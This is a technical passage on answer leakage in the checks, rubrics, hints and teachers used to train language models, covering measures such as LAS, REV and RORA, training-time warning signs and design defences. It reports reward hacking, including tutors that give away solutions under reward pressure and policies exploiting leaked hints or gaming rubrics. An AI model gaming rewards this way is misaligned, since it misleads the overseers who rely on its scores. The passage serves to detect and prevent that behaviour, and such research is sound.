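The simulator gets 50 questions right without explanations and 92 with them, so the naive score is 42 points. LAS is (50 + 10)/2, or 30 points. The background facts added only 10 points, so LAS reduces the inflation but leaves much of it. LAS keeps the larger group from dominating the average, but explanations that restate the answer still get full credit within their own group. Developers should use LAS₀ alone to test whether a hint helps without leaking.

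LAS₀ may cover very few examples. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations, leak the label. They point out that a leaking explanation isn't necessarily bad, since good explanations usually make the answer clear.

### Information that a particular reader can use

Accuracy records only whether a prediction is right, not how confident it is. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use a finer measure called *conditional V-information*. It resembles the conditional mutual information introduced at the start, but counts only what a chosen family of models, V, can extract. If E is the explanation, A the answer and B what the reader already has, then

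$$I_{\mathcal V}(E\to A\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid B,E)$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid B)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\operatorname{mean}\big[-\log f(a\mid b)\big]$$

The second line is the average uncertainty of the best model in the family. To measure a check, a developer can set B to the question and choose a family that resembles the policy. Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 0.5 to the right answer to a yes-or-no question. A useful fact raises that probability to 0.7, a gain of log₂(0.7/0.5), or 0.49 bits. The sentence "The answer is yes" raises it to 0.99, a gain of 0.99 bits, which is about twice the gain from the useful fact.

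To avoid this, Chen and colleagues set B to a sentence that combines the question and answer and adds nothing else. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, it says that they can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. An explanation's REV score is

$$\text{REV}=\log g(a\mid e,b)-\log g'(a\mid b)$$

where g is a model that reads the explanation and this sentence, and g′ reads only the sentence. A restatement should score about zero because the sentence already contains it. On ECQA, REV did give such sentences a low score, whereas LAS and another accuracy-based measure rated them highly.

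But if the baseline sentence reveals the answer completely, there is nothing left for a good explanation to add. In the yes-or-no example, g′ already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, so even the useful fact scores about zero. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, raise this objection and propose a method with three steps:

1. A small model predicts the answer from the explanation alone, and the method identifies the words that most influence its predictions.
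2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, while the correct label stays the same.
3. An evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to ignore whatever changes between them. Its advantage over a model that sees only the question is the RORA score.

They compared the measures on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions. The naive score in the table is the explanation's V-information given the question, without these corrections.

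| Explanation | Naive | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts and the answer | 0.673 | Undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The question and answer as one sentence | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer only | 0.673 | Undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

If true and false are equally common, the highest possible naive score is ln 2, or 0.693. Stating the answer brings the score almost to that limit, whether or not the explanation contains any facts. LAS is undefined in two rows because every explanation there leaks, which leaves one of its groups empty. Only RORA scores the facts about the same with and without the answer, and it ranks both versions above mere restatements. For the facts with the answer added, the naive and RORA scores differ by 0.554 nats, or 0.80 bits, a rough estimate of the leak.

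RORA also agreed better with people's ratings of individual explanations, with a correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.05 for REV. But RORA can remove only the leaks that its small model finds. Jiang and colleagues chose a small model because it can't learn to reason and so relies on shortcuts. RORA would therefore count a leak that takes some reasoning to decode as useful information.

### Signs of leakage during training

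Once training begins, the most direct test is to remove the check. A developer gives the policy the same kind of questions with and without the check's hints and compares the scores over time. If accuracy rises from 62% to 90% with hints but only from 58% to 60% without them, the policy has mostly learned to use the hints. Giving it hints that point to wrong answers would then show whether it takes its answers from them.

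To test a grader or rubric, the developer can have an **independent check** score a sample of recent attempts. A widening gap between the two checks' scores during training is a warning, like the rising share of rubric credits that the outside panel rejected. Lax grading can cause the same gap, so the developer needs to read some of the disputed responses to find the cause. The test won't work if the second check contains the same cues as the first, which can happen even when another model wrote it.

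A developer can easily count **mentions of unseen material** by searching the policy's outputs for phrases such as "the reference solution" when the prompt contained no reference solution. As in the OPSD experiment, a rising count shows only that the policy writes as if it had the solution. This test will miss a policy that uses a leaked answer without mentioning it.

With a privileged teacher, the developer can also track the **divergence between teacher and student** on new questions. If the divergence levels off well above zero, the teacher's predictions may depend on information that the student can't recover. A second run with a teacher that isn't given the solution helps rule out a poor learning rate or a student that is too small as the cause. The copied-bit example showed that a large remaining divergence can be harmless, so it is mainly a reason to examine accuracy and outputs more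 closely.

**Early commitment to an answer** is another possible sign of leakage. The developer can use answer probes to measure how often the policy settles on an answer within, say, the first fifth of an attempt. If this rate rises on the same questions but accuracy without the check hasn't improved, that suggests a shortcut. Comparing different questions would be misleading because a policy also settles early on easy ones.

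The *logit lens* gives a similar reading without interrupting the attempt. It converts the model's internal states into token probabilities. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared it with Patchscopes, another method for decoding internal states, on 8,864 reasoning steps. At the middle layers, the two methods agreed on whether the model had reached the correct answer in 75.6% of steps. In nearly all the others, only Patchscopes found the correct answer. The logit lens may therefore detect a commitment later than it occurred. Like answer probes, it misses early commitment to a wrong answer if the developer looks only for the correct one.

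### Which test to use

The table shows which tests can detect leakage through each of the four routes. The entries are based on how the tests work, not on a trial of all of them on the same checks. The table leaves out label shuffling, which only finds faults in the testing procedure.

| Test | Text the policy reads | Scores | Solutions it imitates | A teacher's targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the question | Yes | No | Yes, without the ending | No |
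| Swap in a wrong reference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leakage judge | Stated answers only | No | Answers stated early | No |
| LAS, REV and RORA | Yes | No | Yes, without the ending | No |
| Remove the check or use an independent one | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mentions of unseen material | Seldom | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stalled divergence | No | No | No | As a warning |
| Early commitment | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

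Before some of the tests, the developer has to cut off the endings of solutions that the policy imitates, because every complete solution states its answer at the end.

The main limit of all these tests is that a reader can find only the leaks it is able to use. Hase and colleagues acted as the simulator themselves for 600 explanations. Their model had failed to predict the answer from the explanation alone in 214 cases, but they succeeded in 87 of those. A developer who trusted the model would have classed all 214 as free of leaks.

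V-information makes this limit precise. When the question is hidden, the starting uncertainty depends only on how common each answer is. Adding more capable models to the family of readers can't increase the uncertainty that remains after reading the check, so the measured leak can't shrink, and a test with a weak classifier gives a minimum. When the question is visible, a stronger reader may also need the check less, so the measured leak can rise or fall. The safest reader is a copy of the policy, trained to predict answers from the checks, and the developer should repeat the test as the policy improves.

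## How to build checks that keep the answer out

Tests can find leaks in an existing check, but a designer can prevent many leaks earlier. The first decision is what the writer of the check gets to read.

### Writing the check without the answer

A writer that never receives the answer can't copy it into a check. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) applies this principle in a test for AI agents that search a simulated company's messages, tickets and documents. A typical question is whether anyone wrote a report after a certain incident. A program works out the correct answer from the company's event log, and a language model then words the question. The model receives the people involved, the date, the type of event and a style of phrasing, but not the answer.

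A second program rejects the wording if it contains the answer, a document's identifier, a leading phrase about what should have happened, or a hypothetical that restates its own outcome. If the program keeps rejecting the model's attempts, it uses a fixed, neutral template instead.

Flynt also balances the answers, so that an agent can't do well by always giving the most common one. For questions about whether an employee could have known something by a certain date, half the answers are yes, a quarter are no because the employee lacked permission to read the document, and a quarter are no because the document didn't exist yet. Questions about whether something happened include both events that did and events that didn't. Flynt limits the number of questions about any one person or type of event, which makes those details less useful for guessing.

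To see what the wording of the questions still revealed, Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on them with and without access to the company's records. The table shows the model's average correctness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Question | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Could the employee have known? | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Did one event lead to another? | 0.220 | 0.063 |
| Did something happen? | 0.487 | 0.359 |

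Flynt considers 0.487 close to chance and attributes the other two scores obtained without records largely to regularities in phrasing. The questions about cause and effect may have a further weakness, because Flynt generates them from links in the event log and doesn't describe balancing them with false links. A model can therefore get partial credit by assuming that the suggested link exists. A blind writer and a filter don't remove every cue. Flynt built these controls for evaluation and didn't train a policy with them.

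Labiad and colleagues tested a blind writer in training, the hint model whose audited hints contained few stated answers. Its prompt told it not to solve the problem, but it could still have worked out some answers and leaked them, since a model of the same size that they trained to answer directly solved 16.3% of the test problems in one attempt. However, the hints also raised the share of problems that Llama-3.3-70B solved within 128 attempts from 26.2% to 34.3%. Llama had no part in the training, so the hints probably did not rely on a code that only the original reader could interpret.

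Hiding the reference answer from the writer of a check has drawbacks. Training a hint writer by its results takes a lot of computation, because scoring eight sets of hints for one problem took 1,024 answers from the larger model and as many verdicts from a judge. A blind writer also can't tell which mistakes matter for a particular problem. It could ask "Did you divide by something that could be zero?" about every equation, which would leak nothing but would often be irrelevant. Blindness does the most harm when the check has to establish facts. The blind rubric that gave full credit for a 0.0% chance of benefit from ivermectin would have been better if its writer had known that the evidence supported no figure. A reasonable compromise is to use a blind writer for text that the policy reads and an informed one for criteria that only a grader reads.

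### Penalizing an answer that becomes too predictable

If the model writing the check has the answer or can work it out, the trainer can penalize it for giving the answer away. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that other models solve them more often. The rewriter doesn't receive the reference answer, but it may solve the problem and include the result in the rewritten question. It earns 1 if the solver is right and loses 1 if the rewrite makes the reference answer much more predictable to a separate judge model.

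The judge measures predictability by *perplexity*. For an answer y\* of L tokens and a question q,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y^{\star}\mid q)=\exp\Big(-\tfrac1L\log P(y^{\star}\mid q)\Big)$$

If the answer is one token, this is 1 divided by its probability. With x for the original question and x′ for the rewrite, the penalty applies when

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y^{\star}\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y^{\star}\mid x')}>5$$

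In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the question is how many real roots p(p(x)) = 0 has when p(x) = x³ − 3x + 1. The answer, 7, has a perplexity of 35.81 given the original question, which is a probability of about 3%. Adding "It can be shown that the answer is seven" lowers the perplexity to 1.10, a probability of about 91%. The ratio of 32.6 triggers the penalty, although a search for the digit 7 would have missed the leak. If the rewriter changes "What is 1+1?" to "Compute the sum of 1 and 1", the answer's perplexity falls only from 1.26 to 1.08. The ratio is 1.17, so the rewriter isn't penalized for an answer that was already obvious.

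The threshold can miss leaks on some kinds of questions. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is the number of bits that the rewrite reveals per answer token, so a threshold of 5 permits about 2.3 bits per token. If a question has four one-token answers to which the judge assigns equal probability, the perplexity starts at 4 and can't fall below 1. The ratio therefore never exceeds 4, and the rewriter could state the answer without penalty. Multiple-choice checks like this would need a lower threshold. The threshold can also miss leaks in long answers, because averaging over all the tokens can hide a leak that concerns only a few of them.

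Zhou and colleagues tested the penalty on rewrites into which they had inserted the answer. It caught about 87% of them with a threshold of 5, but only 50% with a threshold of 10. They also trained a rewriter without the penalty. Accuracy on validation problems rose quickly and then declined, and the final scores were 0.6 to 2.2 points lower across three solvers and two tests. This rewriter still did better than before reinforcement learning, so leakage removed only part of the gain. A rewriter that was given the answer might leak far more.

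### Explanations that stay plausible without the solution

A penalty on predictability doesn't suit worked solutions, because they are supposed to lead to the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model both the question and the solution and trained it to write the reasoning that connects them. Their employer, Sakana AI, compares the model to a teacher who can explain a theorem without rediscovering it.

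The reward has two parts. One is high when a student model that reads the explanation finds the solution probable. By itself, this would reward an explanation that simply repeats the solution. The other part is a penalty on reasoning that the student would be unlikely to write from the question alone. If Dₖ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities at token k of the explanation, the penalty is proportional to

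$$\operatorname{mean}_k D_k+\alpha\max_k D_k$$

where α sets the weight of the largest divergence. Suppose an explanation has 1,000 tokens and gives away the answer at one of them, where the divergence is 4 nats, while it is zero everywhere else. The mean is only 0.004, but the maximum is 4. Without the maximum, the teacher could hide an unjustified step in a long explanation.

Cetin and colleagues compared the explanations with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that had solved the problems itself. Another model had then cleaned up R1's text. The table shows students' average scores on two mathematics tests and one science test after training on 17,000 examples or a sample of 1,000.

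| Student and number of examples | Before training | R1's solutions | Explanations with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7B, 17,000 | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32B, 1,000 | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32B, 17,000 | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

Some of these differences are small. One of the three tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and the 7B students trained on the full set differed by one problem on it. It is still encouraging that these explanations did at least as well as ones a stronger model wrote without seeing the solution, because Lee and colleagues found a 16.2-point loss when a model wrote ordinary solutions with the answer in view. The models that wrote the explanations also differed in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the solution.

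Cetin and colleagues also ranked 16 explanations of each problem by their reward and trained a separate student on each rank. The correlation between rank and the students' scores was above 0.89. This result supports the reward as a whole but doesn't show how much of its value comes from the plausibility penalty.

### Tutors that withhold answers

Tutoring is a direct test of such penalties, because a tutor can raise a student's score immediately by stating the solution. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7B tutor in conversations with a simulated student. After each conversation, the student attempts the problem several times, and the reward is

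$$r=r_{\text{sol}}-\lambda\,(1-r_{\text{ped}})$$

where r_sol is the share of the attempts that are right. Judges look for leaked answers and unhelpful teaching, and r_ped is 1 if they all accept the conversation and 0 otherwise. The table shows how the penalty λ affected the student's improvement and the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution.

| Tutor | Student's improvement, in points | Solution given away |
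|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Rewarding tutors only for the student's success tripled the rate of leakage. Some stated the solution outright, while others asked questions such as "2+3=?" that left the student almost nothing to work out.

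If the penalty is too small, a conversation that leaks the answer can still earn more than one that doesn't. Suppose a student always succeeds after being told the answer and succeeds 30% of the time after help that doesn't reveal it. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, the leaking conversation earns 0.5 and the honest one earns 0.3 on average. With λ above 1, a conversation that the judges reject always earns less than one they accept, so the leaks that remain at λ = 1.5 must come from incomplete training or from conversations that the training judges wrongly accept.

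The drop in improvement from 36.2 to 21.2 points overstates how much learning students lose. The simulated student can still see the conversation when it attempts the problem, so it can score by copying the answer from there. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a later test on related problems would measure learning better. They also used only one student model. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a tutor with a simulated student whose abilities and misconceptions they can vary.

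### Limiting where the answer can go

Graders, critics and teachers often need the answer, so the designer also has to control where it goes after they receive it. The reference and the rubric should be final before an attempt begins, because someone who revises them after reading the attempt may change them to match it. Fixing the reference in advance also satisfies the independence condition for critics.

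The policy's prompt and working environment should contain nothing derived from the reference answer. Answer keys, graders and stored solutions belong on a system the policy has no permission to read.

Ordinary documents can also contain the answer. In Flynt's example, an agent must decide whether an employee could have known on March 5 that a customer might leave, and a report from March 12 lists that customer as a risk. An agent trained on past cases like this could learn to look up what happened later. GroundEval records every document the agent opens and flags those that the employee wasn't allowed to read or that didn't exist yet. If a share v of the agent's actions break the rules, GroundEval multiplies the score by (1 − v)², so a run with 50% violations keeps a quarter of its score. But the record doesn't include material placed in the prompt beforehand, so a clean record doesn't rule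 out a leak.

Feedback given to the policy or to a privileged teacher needs similar limits. A failed test's report can include the input without the expected output. Even just "wrong" reveals a lot if the policy can guess again within the same attempt. With four equally likely answers, a policy that never repeats a guess has a 75% chance of being right by its third guess and is certain to be right by its fourth. The trainer can limit the number of guesses or reward only the first.

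When scores or targets must depend on the reference, the trainer can reward the difference between answer probes instead of their sum, or let the verifier set the direction of each update. Researchers have tested both methods in training. Support for separating answer keys and trimming feedback comes from reasoning about how information travels, not from comparisons of training runs.

### Holding back an independent check

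Leaks that nobody foresaw can get past all of these measures, so the designer also needs a check that never contributes to the reward. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their tutor with a Qwen judge and measured leakage with a Gemma judge. They also scored its teaching quality with a separate model that they kept out of training. The tutor's average score on that model rose from −2.8 with no penalty to 4.4 with λ = 1.5, which suggests that the penalized tutor hadn't merely learned to satisfy the Qwen judge. The Gemma judge was a less independent check because it used the same leakage prompt as the Qwen judge. If that prompt doesn't cover a kind of hint, both judges may miss it.

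A held-back check is most useful when it relies on different evidence. In one of Flynt's examples, an agent wrongly concluded that a page didn't exist. Two language models that read only the question and the response gave the response scores of 0.90 and 0.85, and one praised the agent for checking all of that day's activity. The record of the agent's actions showed it had never opened the page.

A held-back check becomes less reliable the more often a developer uses it to choose between policies, even if no policy trains on it. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests each on 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 54% on average, so a developer who picks it will overestimate its accuracy by about 4 points. The tutors may show a similar effect. Leakage was 10.6%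 with λ = 0.75 but 18.4% with the stronger penalty of λ = 1, probably because of chance differences between training runs, so a developer who chose 0.75 for its lower leakage would be choosing partly on luck.

The check also becomes less useful when a developer uses its results to revise the training reward. Each revision moves some of what the check measures into training, until the results of the check and the reward no longer differ. To slow this down, the developer can use the check rarely, replace its questions and reserve one set for a single final test. These are proposals, and none of the experiments above measured how quickly a check becomes less useful.

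### Drafting a medical rubric

The following example applies these measures to one rubric, though the combination has not been tested in training. A patient writes, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my sore knee?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of bleeding. An expert's answer advises against ibuprofen, recommends paracetamol, suggests an ice pack for 15 minutes, and tells the patient to call a doctor if their stools turn black, a possible sign of internal bleeding.

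| Draft | Criteria | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A: copied from the expert's answer | Advises against ibuprofen; recommends paracetamol; suggests an ice pack for 15 minutes; mentions black stools | Good answers lose marks for leaving out the ice pack |
| B: written from the question alone | Says whether the patient can take ibuprofen; explains why; suggests something for the pain; says when to get help | A grader that doesn't know the answer may accept a confident "yes" |
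| C: draft B with facts from the expert | Advises against ibuprofen because of bleeding; suggests a safer option; names a sign of bleeding; doesn't recommend a similar drug such as naproxen | Reveals the answer if the policy reads it |

The blind writer of draft B decides which topics matter, and the expert's answer then supplies the facts for draft C. The developer adds the naproxen criterion because rubrics drafted from a reference tend to list what an answer should include but little of what it should avoid.

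The plausibility test helps with details from draft A. Someone who had only the question would be unlikely to specify 15 minutes of ice, so the developer drops that detail. The warning about black stools might fail the same test, but it could save a life, so draft C keeps it in a more general form. A clinician has to make such decisions.

Next, the developer measures how much each draft reveals about the answer. Suppose a copy of the policy gives "no" a probability of 0.60 from the question alone, 0.62 after reading draft B and 0.98 after reading draft C. Draft C's perplexity ratio is 1.63, far below Zhou and colleagues' threshold, but the draft reveals 0.71 of the 0.74 bits available. Draft B reveals only 0.05 bits. The developer can therefore give draft B to the policy as guidance, but shows draft C only to the grader.

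The developer finishes both drafts before the first attempt and stores draft C and the expert's answer where the policy can't read them. The policy gets only a total score, because a list of missed criteria would reveal that the answer should mention bleeding.

Finally, a second clinician who has seen neither the rubric nor the expert's answer grades a sample of responses for accuracy and safety. These grades never affect the reward. Suppose the rubric score rises from 60% to 85% while the clinician's grades stay the same, and the disputed responses indiscriminately list symptoms as signs of bleeding. The developer would then correct draft C to require that a response "names a sign of bleeding and no false ones". This correction brings part of the clinician's judgment into training, so the next comparison needs new questions and preferably another clinician.
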